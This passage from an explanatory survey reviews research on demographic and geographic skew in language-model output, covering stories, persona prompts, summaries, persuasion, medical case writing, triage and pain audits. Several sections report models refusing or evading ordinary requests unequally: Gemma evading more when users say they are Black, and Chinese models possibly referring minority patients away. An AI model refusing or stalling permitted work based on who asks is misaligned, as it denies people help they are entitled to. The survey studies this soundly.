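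The more post-training increased the number of countries whose answers a model listed, the more the model's US bias rose (r = 0.95). Larger models also had more US bias. The bias was between 0.23 and 0.30 for questions about language, government and infrastructure, but 0.07 for questions about leisure and culture.

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared countries that share a language by dividing each country's share of the model's answers by its expected share. In Spanish, Spain, Mexico and Argentina were over-represented (a ratio above 1), while Honduras and Bolivia were under-represented (a ratio below 1). In French, Haiti and Mali had lower ratios than France. The ratio rose by only about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in a country's number of speakers. Australia and New Zealand were under-represented in English, so wealth doesn't reliably prevent under-representation.

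Stories can show which kind of person a model writes about by default. For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 short stories from five 2023 models, including ChatGPT and Claude 2. The prompts described characters such as "an American student" without giving a race or gender. Half of the prompts put one character in a stronger position than another, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one.

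Most characters had only a first name, so the researchers estimated race using the names and races of 27 million Florida voters. If 70% of voters with a given name are White and 20% are Black, each character with that name counts as 0.7 of a White person and 0.2 of a Black person. Under this method, the racial mix of a model's characters would roughly match that of the real population if the model used each name as often as real people have it, but could be far off if the model kept reusing a few names.

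Shieh and colleagues report that people from minority groups were hundreds to thousands of times more likely to encounter subordinate portrayals of their identities than representative or empowering ones. Ratios this large usually mean the denominator is close to zero. If 500 struggling students have names typical of a group and only one star student does, the ratio is 500, and a second star student would halve it. The pattern is still bad, but the exact ratio isn't very informative. The models studied are also three years old, and newer ones may choose names differently.

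### Turning a group into a type

Telling a model who the user is may replace a wrong default with a stereotype. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians say it is unacceptable and 42% say it is acceptable. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model assigned 73.9% to "unacceptable" and 0.5% to "acceptable". Across the whole set of questions, naming a country did bring the model's answers closer to that country's, so a higher average score can hide stereotypes like this one.

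Occhipinti and colleagues tested this more thoroughly by adding a line to the prompt that gave the rater's race, gender, age or education. For each text, they calculated

change in match = score with the profile − score without it

against the ratings of the group named in the profile. A faithful model would improve for every group, and the pretrained models did so on average. The post-trained models improved for White people, men, and people with a college degree or only a high school education. They got worse for women, Asian people, Black people and those with graduate degrees. The largest loss for any single trait was 0.033, for Black raters. On offensiveness alone it was 0.074, and for Black women it was 0.087, or about a third of a step on the five-point scale.

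The researchers describe this as a split between majority and minority groups, but it fits that description only loosely. Women are about half the population, and people with graduate degrees are hardly disadvantaged. Comparing each group's real difference from the average rater with the shift that its profile caused is more revealing. These are the figures for offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1:

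| Group | Real difference from the average | Shift in post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half. The models also produced a difference for women that barely exists among actual raters.

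Exaggeration can't be the whole explanation. If the models had started at the average human rating, a shift of 0.080 would have overshot the ratings Black people gave by only 0.028 and still brought the models closer to them. Instead, the match worsened by nearly the full shift, so the models' offensiveness ratings were probably too high from the start. On politeness, where the models' starting ratings were too low (0.38, compared with 0.58 for people), raising them improved the match, even for groups whose real difference was in the opposite direction. A profile can therefore appear to help or harm for reasons that have little to do with how accurately the model represents the group's views.

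Users can also reveal their identity outside role-play. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B complete 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. Some prompts began with the user saying "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or the same sentence with "White" or "Singaporean" in place of "Black". Others did not state an identity, but their instructions were in African American English or Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English.

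Qwen never failed to respond, but Gemma failed to respond 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be White. These two versions of the prompt differ by a single word, so the gap is good evidence that the stated race affected whether Gemma responded. Of the 1,743 failures across all versions, 38 were explicit refusals and the rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt.

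The comparison between stated identity and dialect is less convincing. Gemma evaded about 28% of the requests from users who said they were Black and about 5% of those in African American English. It also evaded roughly 19% of the requests from users who said they were White or Singaporean, but 4% of those in standard English with no introduction. The introductions also included a job and a plea for help, which may have increased evasion whichever identity the user stated. The researchers represented the dialect with a single line of text that they drafted with a model's help, so the result may not apply to people who speak it.

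Dialect can affect both whether a model answers and what it assumes about a person's character. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji, who wrote 260 sets of sentences with the same meaning in four varieties of English. Ten open models judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, using words such as "reliable" and "shady". The researchers found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes.

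Earlier comparisons of standard American English with African American English couldn't separate race from prestige. Adding Standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin let Abdullah and Orji test the two separately. Models that react only to signs of African heritage should rate both Nigerian varieties alike, while models that react only to prestige should rate Standard Nigerian English about as highly as standard American English.

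A model's answers may look even-handed even when its internal processing differs by group. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) examined three small models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. They averaged each model's internal activations for sentences by self-described experts, subtracted the average for sentences by novices, and used the result as a scale of expertise. They then asked 2,000 questions about people's jobs and added the user's race, gender or income. Race and gender changed the expertise score but had little effect on the reading level of the answers, while income affected both.

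The expertise scores didn't consistently favour dominant groups. One model scored White and Black users above Hispanic and Asian users, while another gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Fuentes and Mueller also showed that the scale can affect decisions. When they pushed Llama 3 8B's activations towards "novice", it recommended hiring 41% of applicants for a computing job instead of 95%. This deliberate push may be far stronger than the effect of a user's race, so the result shows how discrimination could arise, but not how large it is likely to be.

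Letting a model reason before it answers may reduce stereotyping. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reductions of up to 91% on tests based on the implicit associations that psychologists study in people, though the effect varied with the model and the kind of stereotype. Most leading models now reason this way, so audits that switch reasoning off could overstate the bias users encounter.

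### What a summary leaves out

Summaries are a good way to test what a model omits because researchers know exactly what text it was given. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, gave three small models 154 interviews in which Americans described the chapters of their lives. The interviews averaged about 3,500 words and had never been online. Of the interviewees, 57% were White, 43% Black and 64% women. Each model summarized every interview five times and listed the person's core values.

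To see what the summaries amplified, the researchers counted words linked to emotions and subjects such as family. If a is the rate in the summaries and b is the rate in the person's own account, the measure is

relative change = 2(a − b) ÷ (|a| + |b|)

If family words make up 3% of the summaries and 2% of the interview, the result is 0.4. The direction of the change varied by group and model. White men's stories became more positive, and the language about these men moved furthest towards competence. All three models' summaries made Black men sound warmer. White women's stories gained more emphasis on leisure than Black women's.

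A second measure compared the core values a model listed for the same interview with and without the person's race and gender in the prompt, so a change can't reflect a real difference between people. When the prompt included race and gender, all three models mentioned self-awareness or personal growth less often for Black men. One model mentioned hard work more often for White men and less often for White women.

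Some of these findings are probably due to chance. The main results cover 20 values, four groups and three models, or 240 comparisons. About a dozen would pass the researchers' 5% threshold even if race and gender had no effect. The result for Black men is more credible because it appeared in every model.

Three psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries. They found racial stereotypes in up to 21% of the summaries of Black people's stories and in none of those of White people's stories. But they found more gender stereotypes about men than about women, and rated the summaries of women's stories as more accurate for all three models. Because the eight interviews included only two people from each combination of race and gender, one unusual life story could change these results a lot.

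The most serious omissions were of painful events. Summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. In another interview, a woman spoke at length about being sexually abused as a child, and her summary didn't mention it. A model also reduced one man's life to addiction and left out his early success at school, which was an important part of how he explained what happened to him.

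These examples don't establish that models omit more from minority groups' stories. Subbiah and colleagues had planned to ask the psychologists about significant omissions but dropped those questions after a misunderstanding about which part of the interview the summaries covered. In a better test, people would list the most important events before seeing any summary, and researchers would then compare the proportion missing for each group. This would also show whether models leave out painful events for everyone, perhaps because post-training makes them cautious. Leaving out these events could still harm some groups more, if their members have more of them to report.

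### Whether skewed text changes people's minds

A skewed narrative does more damage if people come to believe it. In an early experiment, described in Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), more than 1,500 people were asked to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose AI writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write in support of that side as those who had no assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

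Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this with two experiments on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. The 2,582 participants wrote about an issue with biased autocomplete suggestions, and a survey afterwards showed that their attitudes had moved towards the suggestions, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and adds that people's attitudes shifted even when they didn't accept the suggested text. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning participants about the bias didn't prevent the effect, and that the suggestions persuaded people more than ready-made arguments did.

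Reading has a smaller but still measurable effect. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and others had no summary. The table gives the effect of each kind of summary in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
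|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | +0.09 | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 | −0.23 |

The shifts of 0.09 and 0.04 are not statistically significant, so only the summaries of harms clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Even a modest shift could matter if everyone sees the same summary. If a population is evenly split on a policy and its attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of −0.23 would reduce support from 50% to about 41%, and a shift of +0.04 would raise it to about 52%.

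In all these experiments, the researchers slanted the text on purpose. An ordinary chatbot's skew is usually milder and less consistent, so its effect is probably smaller in a single conversation. Its effect over years of use could be smaller or larger, and experiments with one short task can't show which.

The persuasion may work partly by omission. In the 2026 co-writing study *Reactive Writers*, participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had already selected which ideas they saw. A writer can reject every claim that seems false and still produce a one-sided essay if the assistant leaves out opposing arguments. This would help explain why warnings about bias don't work well, since a warning doesn't supply the missing arguments.

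There is less evidence on whether skewed text changes how people see social groups. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, around 190 participants chose personality traits for men and women, first alone and then with a simulated AI recommender that used character descriptions from GPT-3.5. Descriptions that fitted gender stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotyped, and descriptions that challenged the stereotypes reversed the pattern. The effect was very large, accounting for about 60% of the variance that other factors left unexplained. But participants could see the recommendations as they chose, so they may have followed the advice without changing their beliefs about men and women.

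## How skew shows in health answers

Researchers have looked for skew in the patients models generate as examples of a disease, in the advice models give when only the patient's identity changes, and in the information models give about different groups' illnesses. A model that does well on one of these tests may do badly on another. For example, a model might describe nearly every patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, as Black, but recommend the same painkillers to Black and White patients with kidney stones. It might also lack any information about the high rate of cervical cancer among Hmong Americans.

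### The patients models imagine

Medical teachers can use language models to write practice cases for students. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, asked two models that reason before they answer, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, for American cases of 18 conditions. They used ten wordings and ran each one 100 times, which gave 36,000 cases in all. For each condition and group, they calculated

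misrepresentation = group's share of the model's cases − group's share of real patients

The table gives the median across the 18 conditions, in percentage points:

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 | +31 |
| White | −8 | −21 |
| Hispanic | −14 | −9 |
| Asian | −5 | −4 |
| Women | −27 | −23 |

The errors varied a lot between conditions. For Black patients, o3-mini's ranged from 12 points too few to 75 points too many.

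These two models usually generated too few White patients, whereas a model that defaulted to the majority would generate too many. Associations between race and particular diseases are a better explanation, especially since White was the most-mentioned group for almost every disease in the corpus that Cross-Care examined. Docking and colleagues also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 of its cases. The model chose a patient's race using phrases such as "more prevalent in", without citing actual figures.

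A group can have the highest risk of a disease and still be a minority of the patients. Suppose a disease is three times as common among Black Americans, who are about 14% of the population, as among everyone else. Black people would then make up about 33% of the patients (3 × 14 ÷ (3 × 14 + 86)). A model that always picks the group in which the disease is more prevalent would describe a Black patient every time, overstating their share by about 67 percentage points.

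Practice cases are supposed to be typical, so a model can reasonably write one about a Black patient with sarcoidosis. But if a teacher requests fifty cases and every patient is Black, students might become slow to suspect the disease in an Asian patient, or too quick to suspect it in a Black one. Docking and colleagues didn't test whether this happens. They suggest giving the model the real proportions, or showing it the cases it has already written.

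Newer models did no better than GPT-4, which had over-represented Black patients by a median of 15 points in an earlier study. The comparison is loose because the prompts differed. Still, reasoning does not seem to have helped here, although it reduced stereotyping on tests of implicit associations. Writing out reasoning about who gets a disease may introduce the stereotype before the model answers.

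Chinese models provide a useful contrast, because the majority in China is Han. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, had three of them write cases of hypertension, diabetes and hepatitis B and state each patient's ethnicity. They analysed 8,289 cases. The table shows the percentage of patients from ethnic minorities:

| Disease | Real patients | Qwen | Ernie | Baichuan |
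|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 10.3% | 20.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 7.5% | 20.2% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Hepatitis B | 11.6% | 27.0% | 1.1% | 0% |

Ernie and Baichuan erred in the direction the argument about majorities predicts, and Qwen erred in the opposite direction. Averaging the models' answers would hide both errors; for diabetes, the average is 7.4%, almost exactly the true figure.

The temperature settings could explain some of this. Liu and colleagues used the models' defaults, which were 0.3 for Baichuan, 0.7 for Ernie and 0.85 for Qwen. If a model gives minority patients a probability of 10%, a temperature of 0.3 cuts this to 0.07%, or less than one patient in the roughly 900 cases per disease. A temperature of 0.7 cuts it to about 4%, and 0.85 to about 7%. Temperature could account for Baichuan's result and part of Ernie's, but not for Qwen's. Liu and colleagues didn't vary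 the temperature because it had made no significant difference in an earlier pilot test.

Chinese medical records also routinely state the patient's ethnicity, even when it is Han, so the majority is less likely to go unmentioned than White Americans are. This may be why two of the three models readily produced Han patients. The choice of diseases matters too. Docking and colleagues included conditions with strong racial stereotypes in American medicine, such as sarcoidosis and lupus, while hypertension and diabetes are common everywhere.

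All three Chinese models generated too many male patients. Women are 57.6% of hypertension patients in China but only 20.8% of those Ernie generated. In the American results, by contrast, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 mostly exaggerated the share of whichever sex was already more common among real patients.

### Whether advice changes with the patient's identity

Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran the largest test of medical advice. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected over 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. According to UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, the models were also more likely to send Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients for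 urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations, even without a clinical need.

The income result is the clearest case of allocative harm, since poorer patients got less of something useful. In the other results, marginalized patients got more care of a kind they may not have needed. An unnecessary psychiatric assessment can be insulting, and it can delay the right diagnosis if a doctor starts treating a physical symptom as a mental one.

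The size of the effect depended heavily on the question. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study with 500 cases, compared each group with a patient whose background the prompt didn't mention:

| Decision | Models with a significant difference, out of 9 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 2 | Homeless patients, Gemma 2 9B: +3.0% |
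| Further tests | 4 | High-income patients, Qwen 2 72B: +7.4% |
| Where to treat | 7 | Homeless patients, Phi 3.5 mini: +13.6% |
| Mental health assessment | 9 | Homeless patients, GPT-4o: +73.3% |

Race had very little effect on urgency. Across the nine models, scores for Black, Native American, transgender and homeless patients each rose by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some of the smaller differences could be chance. There were 828 comparisons (23 groups, nine models and four questions), and about 41 would pass a 5% threshold even if identity had no effect. The 2.7% rise in urgency for Black and Native American patients in Llama 3.1 70B (p = 0.035) is the kind of finding that often fails to replicate. Chance can't explain the results on mental health. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the patterns in the published version remained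 significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and that the rate of mental health referrals for LGBTQIA+ groups was six to seven times the rate for others.

In the earlier version, Omar and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they couldn't measure how much the answers varied by chance. This matters less than it would for a flip rate, because random variation tends to cancel out over 500 cases. But their overall bias score used the absolute differences between groups, which noise increases on average. If every answer to a yes-or-no question were a coin flip, the expected absolute difference between two groups of 500 would still be about 2.5 points, so a small bias score is weak evidence of bias.

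Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, also found the clearest differences in mental health referrals. They asked ten models about 100 patients with digestive complaints, including whether each one needed an endoscopy. The odds of a mental health referral were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients as for patients with no stated background, and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients. If 20% of the patients with no stated background got a referral, 29% of the Black homeless patients would. The two studies share several researchers, and both used cases written by a language model, so this isn't a fully independent replication.

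### A test that found almost nothing

Young and Matthews reached a very different result for pain care. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, using six cases of their own and 50 that a clinician had written for an older test called Q-Pain. They compared each patient with a White man who had the same complaint. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six remained significant when they corrected only within each model, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

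The evidence against a difference is much stronger for pain ratings than for opioid offers. On the Q-Pain cases, the study could rule out any difference in ratings larger than about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. For opioid offers, it could rule out only differences above 16 percentage points, and disparities among real doctors can be smaller than that. In one emergency department study that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid for similar pain. Most of the models probably don't have a gap that large, since 229 of the 238 comparisons excluded a difference of more than 10 points. But about half of the configurations offered opioids to nearly every White man, and cases in which almost everyone gets the drug are weak evidence about closer decisions.

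Some of the study's side results show other auditors how prompts and names can distort findings. In a pilot, the prompt included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time, which made a disparity impossible to detect. Gemma 3 rated the other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than that of a White man called Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than that of one called Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the study, the researchers might have concluded that the model was slightly biased against White men.

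### Why the two studies disagree

Omar's results and those of Young and Matthews conflict less than they appear to, and both could be right. The studies mostly tested different things. Omar's largest effects involve housing, income, sexuality and mental health referrals, while Young and Matthews tested only race and sex in pain care. On race, which both studies tested, Omar's effect on urgency was under 2 points, and Young and Matthews could not have detected an effect that small in opioid offers.

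The two studies also used different comparisons. Omar compared labelled patients with an unlabelled one, while Young and Matthews compared each patient with a White man. If a model became slightly more cautious whenever a prompt mentioned any race, only Omar's method would show a difference for Black patients. The type of cue seems less important. Young and Matthews expected names to reveal a bias that explicit labels might suppress, but the results were similar with both.

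The age of the models probably explains part of the disagreement. GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different treatment by race and gender on the Q-Pain cases. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* summarizes a study in which GPT-3.5 predicted death for 56.5% of White patients and up to 62.3% of Black patients. Omar and colleagues ran their earlier tests in September 2024, on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, two years before Young and Matthews ran theirs. But older models are not biased on every task. Llama 3.2 3B, also released in September 2024, gave every patient the same pain rating on Young and Matthews's cases.

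Noise floors matter most for audits that report how often answers change. Young and Matthews found that, at the median, changing the patient's identity altered the answer only 0.5 points more often than rerunning the same prompt with a new random seed.

Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. Individual models recommended the high opioid dose for the White man from 6% to 93% of the time. Turning on DeepSeek's reasoning lowered its rate of opioid offers by 9 to 13 percentage points for all patients. A hospital's choice of model and settings could therefore affect a Black patient's pain treatment much more than the patient's race does.

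### Audits of emergency triage

Triage is the sorting of emergency patients by urgency, and the main danger is undertriage, or rating a patient as less urgent than they are. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten open models on 352 real records of children. They added one line about the patient's background to each record and told the models to ignore such information. The table shows how often each line changed the rating of one model, Qwen 2.5 7B:

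| Added line | Less urgent | More urgent | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 1.7 points less urgent |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 2.0 points less urgent |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 9.4 points less urgent |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% | 8.2 points more urgent |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 17.6 points less urgent |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% | 13.1 points more urgent |
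| Arrived on a weekday in the daytime | 16.5% | 3.4% | 13.1 points less urgent |

Adding "Black" changed 19% of the ratings, adding "White" changed 16%, and adding the line about arriving on a weekday changed 20%. The net changes for "Black" and "White" differ by 0.3 points, or about one child in 352. Most of the effect of adding race therefore seems to come from having an extra line of text.

The usual noise floor would have missed this. Aljohani and colleagues had the models always choose the likeliest answer, and seven of the ten, including this one, gave identical ratings every time the prompt was the same. A floor of zero makes any change look like bias. A better control is a line that should make no difference to anyone, such as the time of arrival. (One model, MedGemma 4B PT, was so erratic that it gave the same rating in all five runs for under 4% of the children, and the researchers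 dropped it.)

Housing and language both affected the urgency the model assigned to patients, and the effects disadvantaged those who were better off. The model treated homeless children as more urgent and children with stable homes as less urgent. Some caution may be sensible when a child's family needs an interpreter, because staff could have an incomplete history. But the children's symptoms had not changed, and giving one patient priority can make another wait longer.

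Bigger and more specialized models were often less stable. Adding a line about race or language changed 53% of the ratings from GPT-OSS 120B and 72% of those from a text-only version of MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google. When Aljohani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on about 117,000 triage cases, the share of ratings that changed fell from 19% to under 5%. The model still responded properly to serious symptoms, rating every child more urgent when the researchers added a seizure. The result is promising, but nurses assigned the ratings used for fine-tuning, and human triage has disparities too. The model could have learned them from the wording of the notes, and a test that only adds a line about race wouldn't detect them.

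Another audit shows how much the stability of answers depends on the task. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added a phrase such as "a 45-year-old Black male" to the start of 150 medical exam questions. This changed 20.3% of the answers across six models, and 16% for MedGemma 27B, the most stable model. These changes are hard to interpret as bias because the phrase also gave an age of 45 whenever the question didn't open with an age, even when the patient was a newborn.

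Audits that vary the patient's sex have also had mixed results. A study at Bordeaux University Hospital used a language model to rate the urgency of more than 150,000 emergency admissions as if the patient were male or female. The same case got a less urgent rating about 2.1% more often when the patient was presented as a woman, according to *EQUITRIAGE* (2026). In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) created 12 versions of each of about 190 real patient cases, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial categories. They found that differences by sex were larger in some racial groups, which an audit that tests race and sex separately could miss.

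Flip rates for sex can be much higher than 2%. In an earlier triage audit by Young and Matthews, swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of ratings in five commercial models. *EQUITRIAGE* treats a rate above 5% as more than random variation, but Bellibatlu and colleagues measured noise floors of up to 23.7%. A fixed 5% threshold will therefore flag some models that are merely inconsistent.

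Accuracy matters more to patients than consistency. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, a comparison of 1,505 children's cases, ChatGPT 4o gave the right triage level for 75.9% of girls and 76.3% of boys. Nurses were right for 53.5% of girls and 52.7% of boys. The similar average accuracy for girls and boys is reassuring, although the kinds of mistakes could still differ by sex.

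The Chinese models' advice was also unstable, and some of the differences favoured the majority. In the study by Liu and colleagues, changing the patient's ethnicity significantly altered the ranking of the correct diagnosis in 7 of 19 cases, though no ethnic group consistently did better. However, the models referred minority patients to other hospitals more often than Han patients, which the researchers see as a possible refusal to treat them. The models also rated Han patients as having healthier relationships. These findings fit the argument about majority dominance better than most of the American evidence does.

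Together, the American audits give stronger evidence of skew by social circumstances than by race. Young and Matthews describe a triage audit that checked models' decisions against what later happened to patients. It found harmful changes in priority for homeless patients and those with a history of psychiatric illness or drug use, but none for race, language or insurance. They also cite a preregistered test of hiring, lending and triage in which the applications differed only by name, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Developers may have trained the obvious racial differences out of their models and paid less attention to homelessness, which would explain the pattern, but none of these audits tested that explanation.

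### What models know about different groups

A model that treats everyone alike can still serve a group badly if it has learned something false about that group. Race-based medicine is a familiar source of such errors. For years, American laboratories multiplied Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 1.16, so an estimate of 18 became 21. Patients in the United States can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimate is 20 or below, so this adjustment could delay a Black patient's transplant. In 2021, American kidney specialists recommended a formula that does not use race.

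In 2023, Jesutofunmi Omiye and colleagues tested whether four commercial models repeated debunked ideas of this kind, asking each model nine questions five times. Young and Matthews report that every model gave at least some race-based answers and that the answers varied when the researchers repeated a question. *Same child, different risk* cites the result as evidence that commercial models spread harmful medical misconceptions.

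Those models are long out of date, and the later audits of pain and triage did not repeat the nine questions. Young and Matthews's results are relevant to one of the old myths, that Black people feel less pain. In one study they cite, half of the White medical students and trainee doctors held false beliefs about biological differences between races, and those who did gave a Black patient lower pain ratings. The 17 models' ratings show no sign of this. The models might still give an outdated answer to a direct question about kidney formulas.

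Outdated medical ideas are a slightly different problem from majority dominance. The race-adjusted formula appears in decades of respectable papers and textbooks, while the correction appears only in those from the last few years. A model that matches the frequencies in its training text could favour the older view even if Black doctors had written half of that text. Adding recent text, or having the model search current guidelines, would help more than adding text by minority authors.

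Broad categories also cause ignorance about the smaller groups within them. Balasuriya Mudiyanselage, Jayprakash and colleagues (2025), in *Disaggregated Health Data in LLMs*, asked GPT-3.5 what health problems people in each of 21 Asian American groups should worry about. They collected 1,000 answers per group and compared them with the answers for "Asian American" in general. On average, 63% of the conditions listed for a group were also on the general list.

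The most serious omission described is cervical cancer in Hmong women, whose families come mainly from the highlands of South-East Asia. In California, their rate of the disease was 36.6 per 100,000, compared with 11.8 for Asian and Pacific Islander women overall and 8.0 for non-Hispanic White women. GPT-3.5's answers didn't convey this risk.

An overall rate hides a small group because it is a weighted average:

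overall rate = Σ (group's share of the population × group's rate)

If Hmong women were 2% of the Asian and Pacific Islander women in these figures, leaving them out would lower the overall rate only from 11.8 to 11.3. A model trained on articles that give the overall rate can therefore learn a number that is accurate for the whole group but far too low for a Hmong patient. Collecting more text about "Asian" patients wouldn't fix this unless the text gave rates for each group.

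The general category "Asian American" also fit some groups much better than others. Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues ranked conditions by how often GPT-3.5 mentioned them for each group, then compared each ranking with the one for Asian Americans in general. Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings) was 0.77 for Chinese and Taiwanese Americans, 0.38 for Hmong Americans and 0.22 for Indian Americans. In GPT-3.5's answers, "Asian American" thus meant something close to "East Asian American". Population size can't explain this, because Indian Americans are one of the largest Asian groups in the country. The difference matters for diseases such as type 2 diabetes, which affects 4.3% of Chinese Americans but is much more common among Indian and Pakistani Americans.

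This study is limited by its use of a single broad prompt and of GPT-3.5, which was already an old model when the researchers collected the answers in 2024. A model may leave a condition out of a general list but still produce the information when asked directly. Asking which Asian American groups have high rates of cervical cancer would test this better, though the broad prompt is closer to what an ordinary user might ask.

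The audits often use categories that are too broad to find such problems. Docking and colleagues had one category for all Asian patients and none for Native Americans. Liu and colleagues put all of China's minorities in one category, although the government recognizes 55. The minority patients that Qwen over-represented could all have come from two or three of the larger peoples.

### Products in use and real patients

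Most of these studies tested models through a programming interface, with a prompt that few patients or doctors would write. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) instead tested the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and varied the patient's race, sex, access to care and family's opinion of the symptoms, which gave 960 responses. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

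Race and sex had no statistically significant effect. ChatGPT Health undertriaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients, but the data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for White patients. A gap at the top of that range would be a serious injustice. In one case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, the product undertriaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight White patients. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 28% of the time, so some are bound to appear among 60 cases.

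The product had bigger problems that affected everyone. It failed to send patients to the emergency department in 52% of responses to clear emergencies, although these came from only two conditions, asthma and ketoacidosis. In borderline cases, it was much more likely to give a different recommendation when the prompt mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor.

Some of these general weaknesses could still hurt poorer people more. ChatGPT Health recommended the right level of urgency in 78% of responses when the prompt included test results and vital signs, and in 55% when the prompt included only symptoms. People who can't afford a doctor's visit are less likely to have test results to type in, so they could get worse advice even if race and income have no direct effect on the product's answers. Test results didn't seem to help in emergencies. Undertriage seemed slightly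 more common when they were included, though that difference could easily be chance.

Ramaswamy and colleagues note that real users also introduce errors by leaving out symptoms and misapplying good advice. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that performance in real triage matters most, and cites a randomized study of how members of the public use models for medical help. If people who are less fluent in English leave out more symptoms, even a perfectly consistent model could serve them worse.

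None of the audits described here followed patients to see whether a model's skewed advice harmed them. The closest evidence comes from models checked against hospital records. Liu and colleagues cite one, trained on clinical notes, that was significantly worse at predicting which Black patients would return to hospital within 30 days. An older algorithm, which wasn't a language model, shows that such harm can be real. American hospitals used it to choose patients for extra care, and it used past spending to measure illness. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, it ranked them below White patients who were no sicker. Researchers could study it because it had scored real people whose later health was on record.

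Measuring the same thing for language models is feasible but requires many patients. Suppose doctors undertriage 15% of patients, and a hospital wants to know whether a model widens the gap between two groups by 2 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, it would need about 40,000 patients, with 10,000 from each group seen with the model and 10,000 from each seen without it. That is a small fraction of the more than 150 million visits American emergency departments receive each year. In 2025, Mount Sinai announced plans to test models in hospitals, which could supply some of this evidence if the trials are large enough and report results by group.

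## How skew shows in legal answers

A dismissed worker's rights can differ between Toronto and Texas, whereas a treatment for kidney stones that works in one will usually work in the other. A chatbot can therefore give a clear, accurate legal answer that is useless to the person asking because it describes another country's law. Its answers may also be more reliable for some places than for others, favour one side's reading of a disputed text, or treat suspects differently because of who they are.

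### The legal system a model assumes

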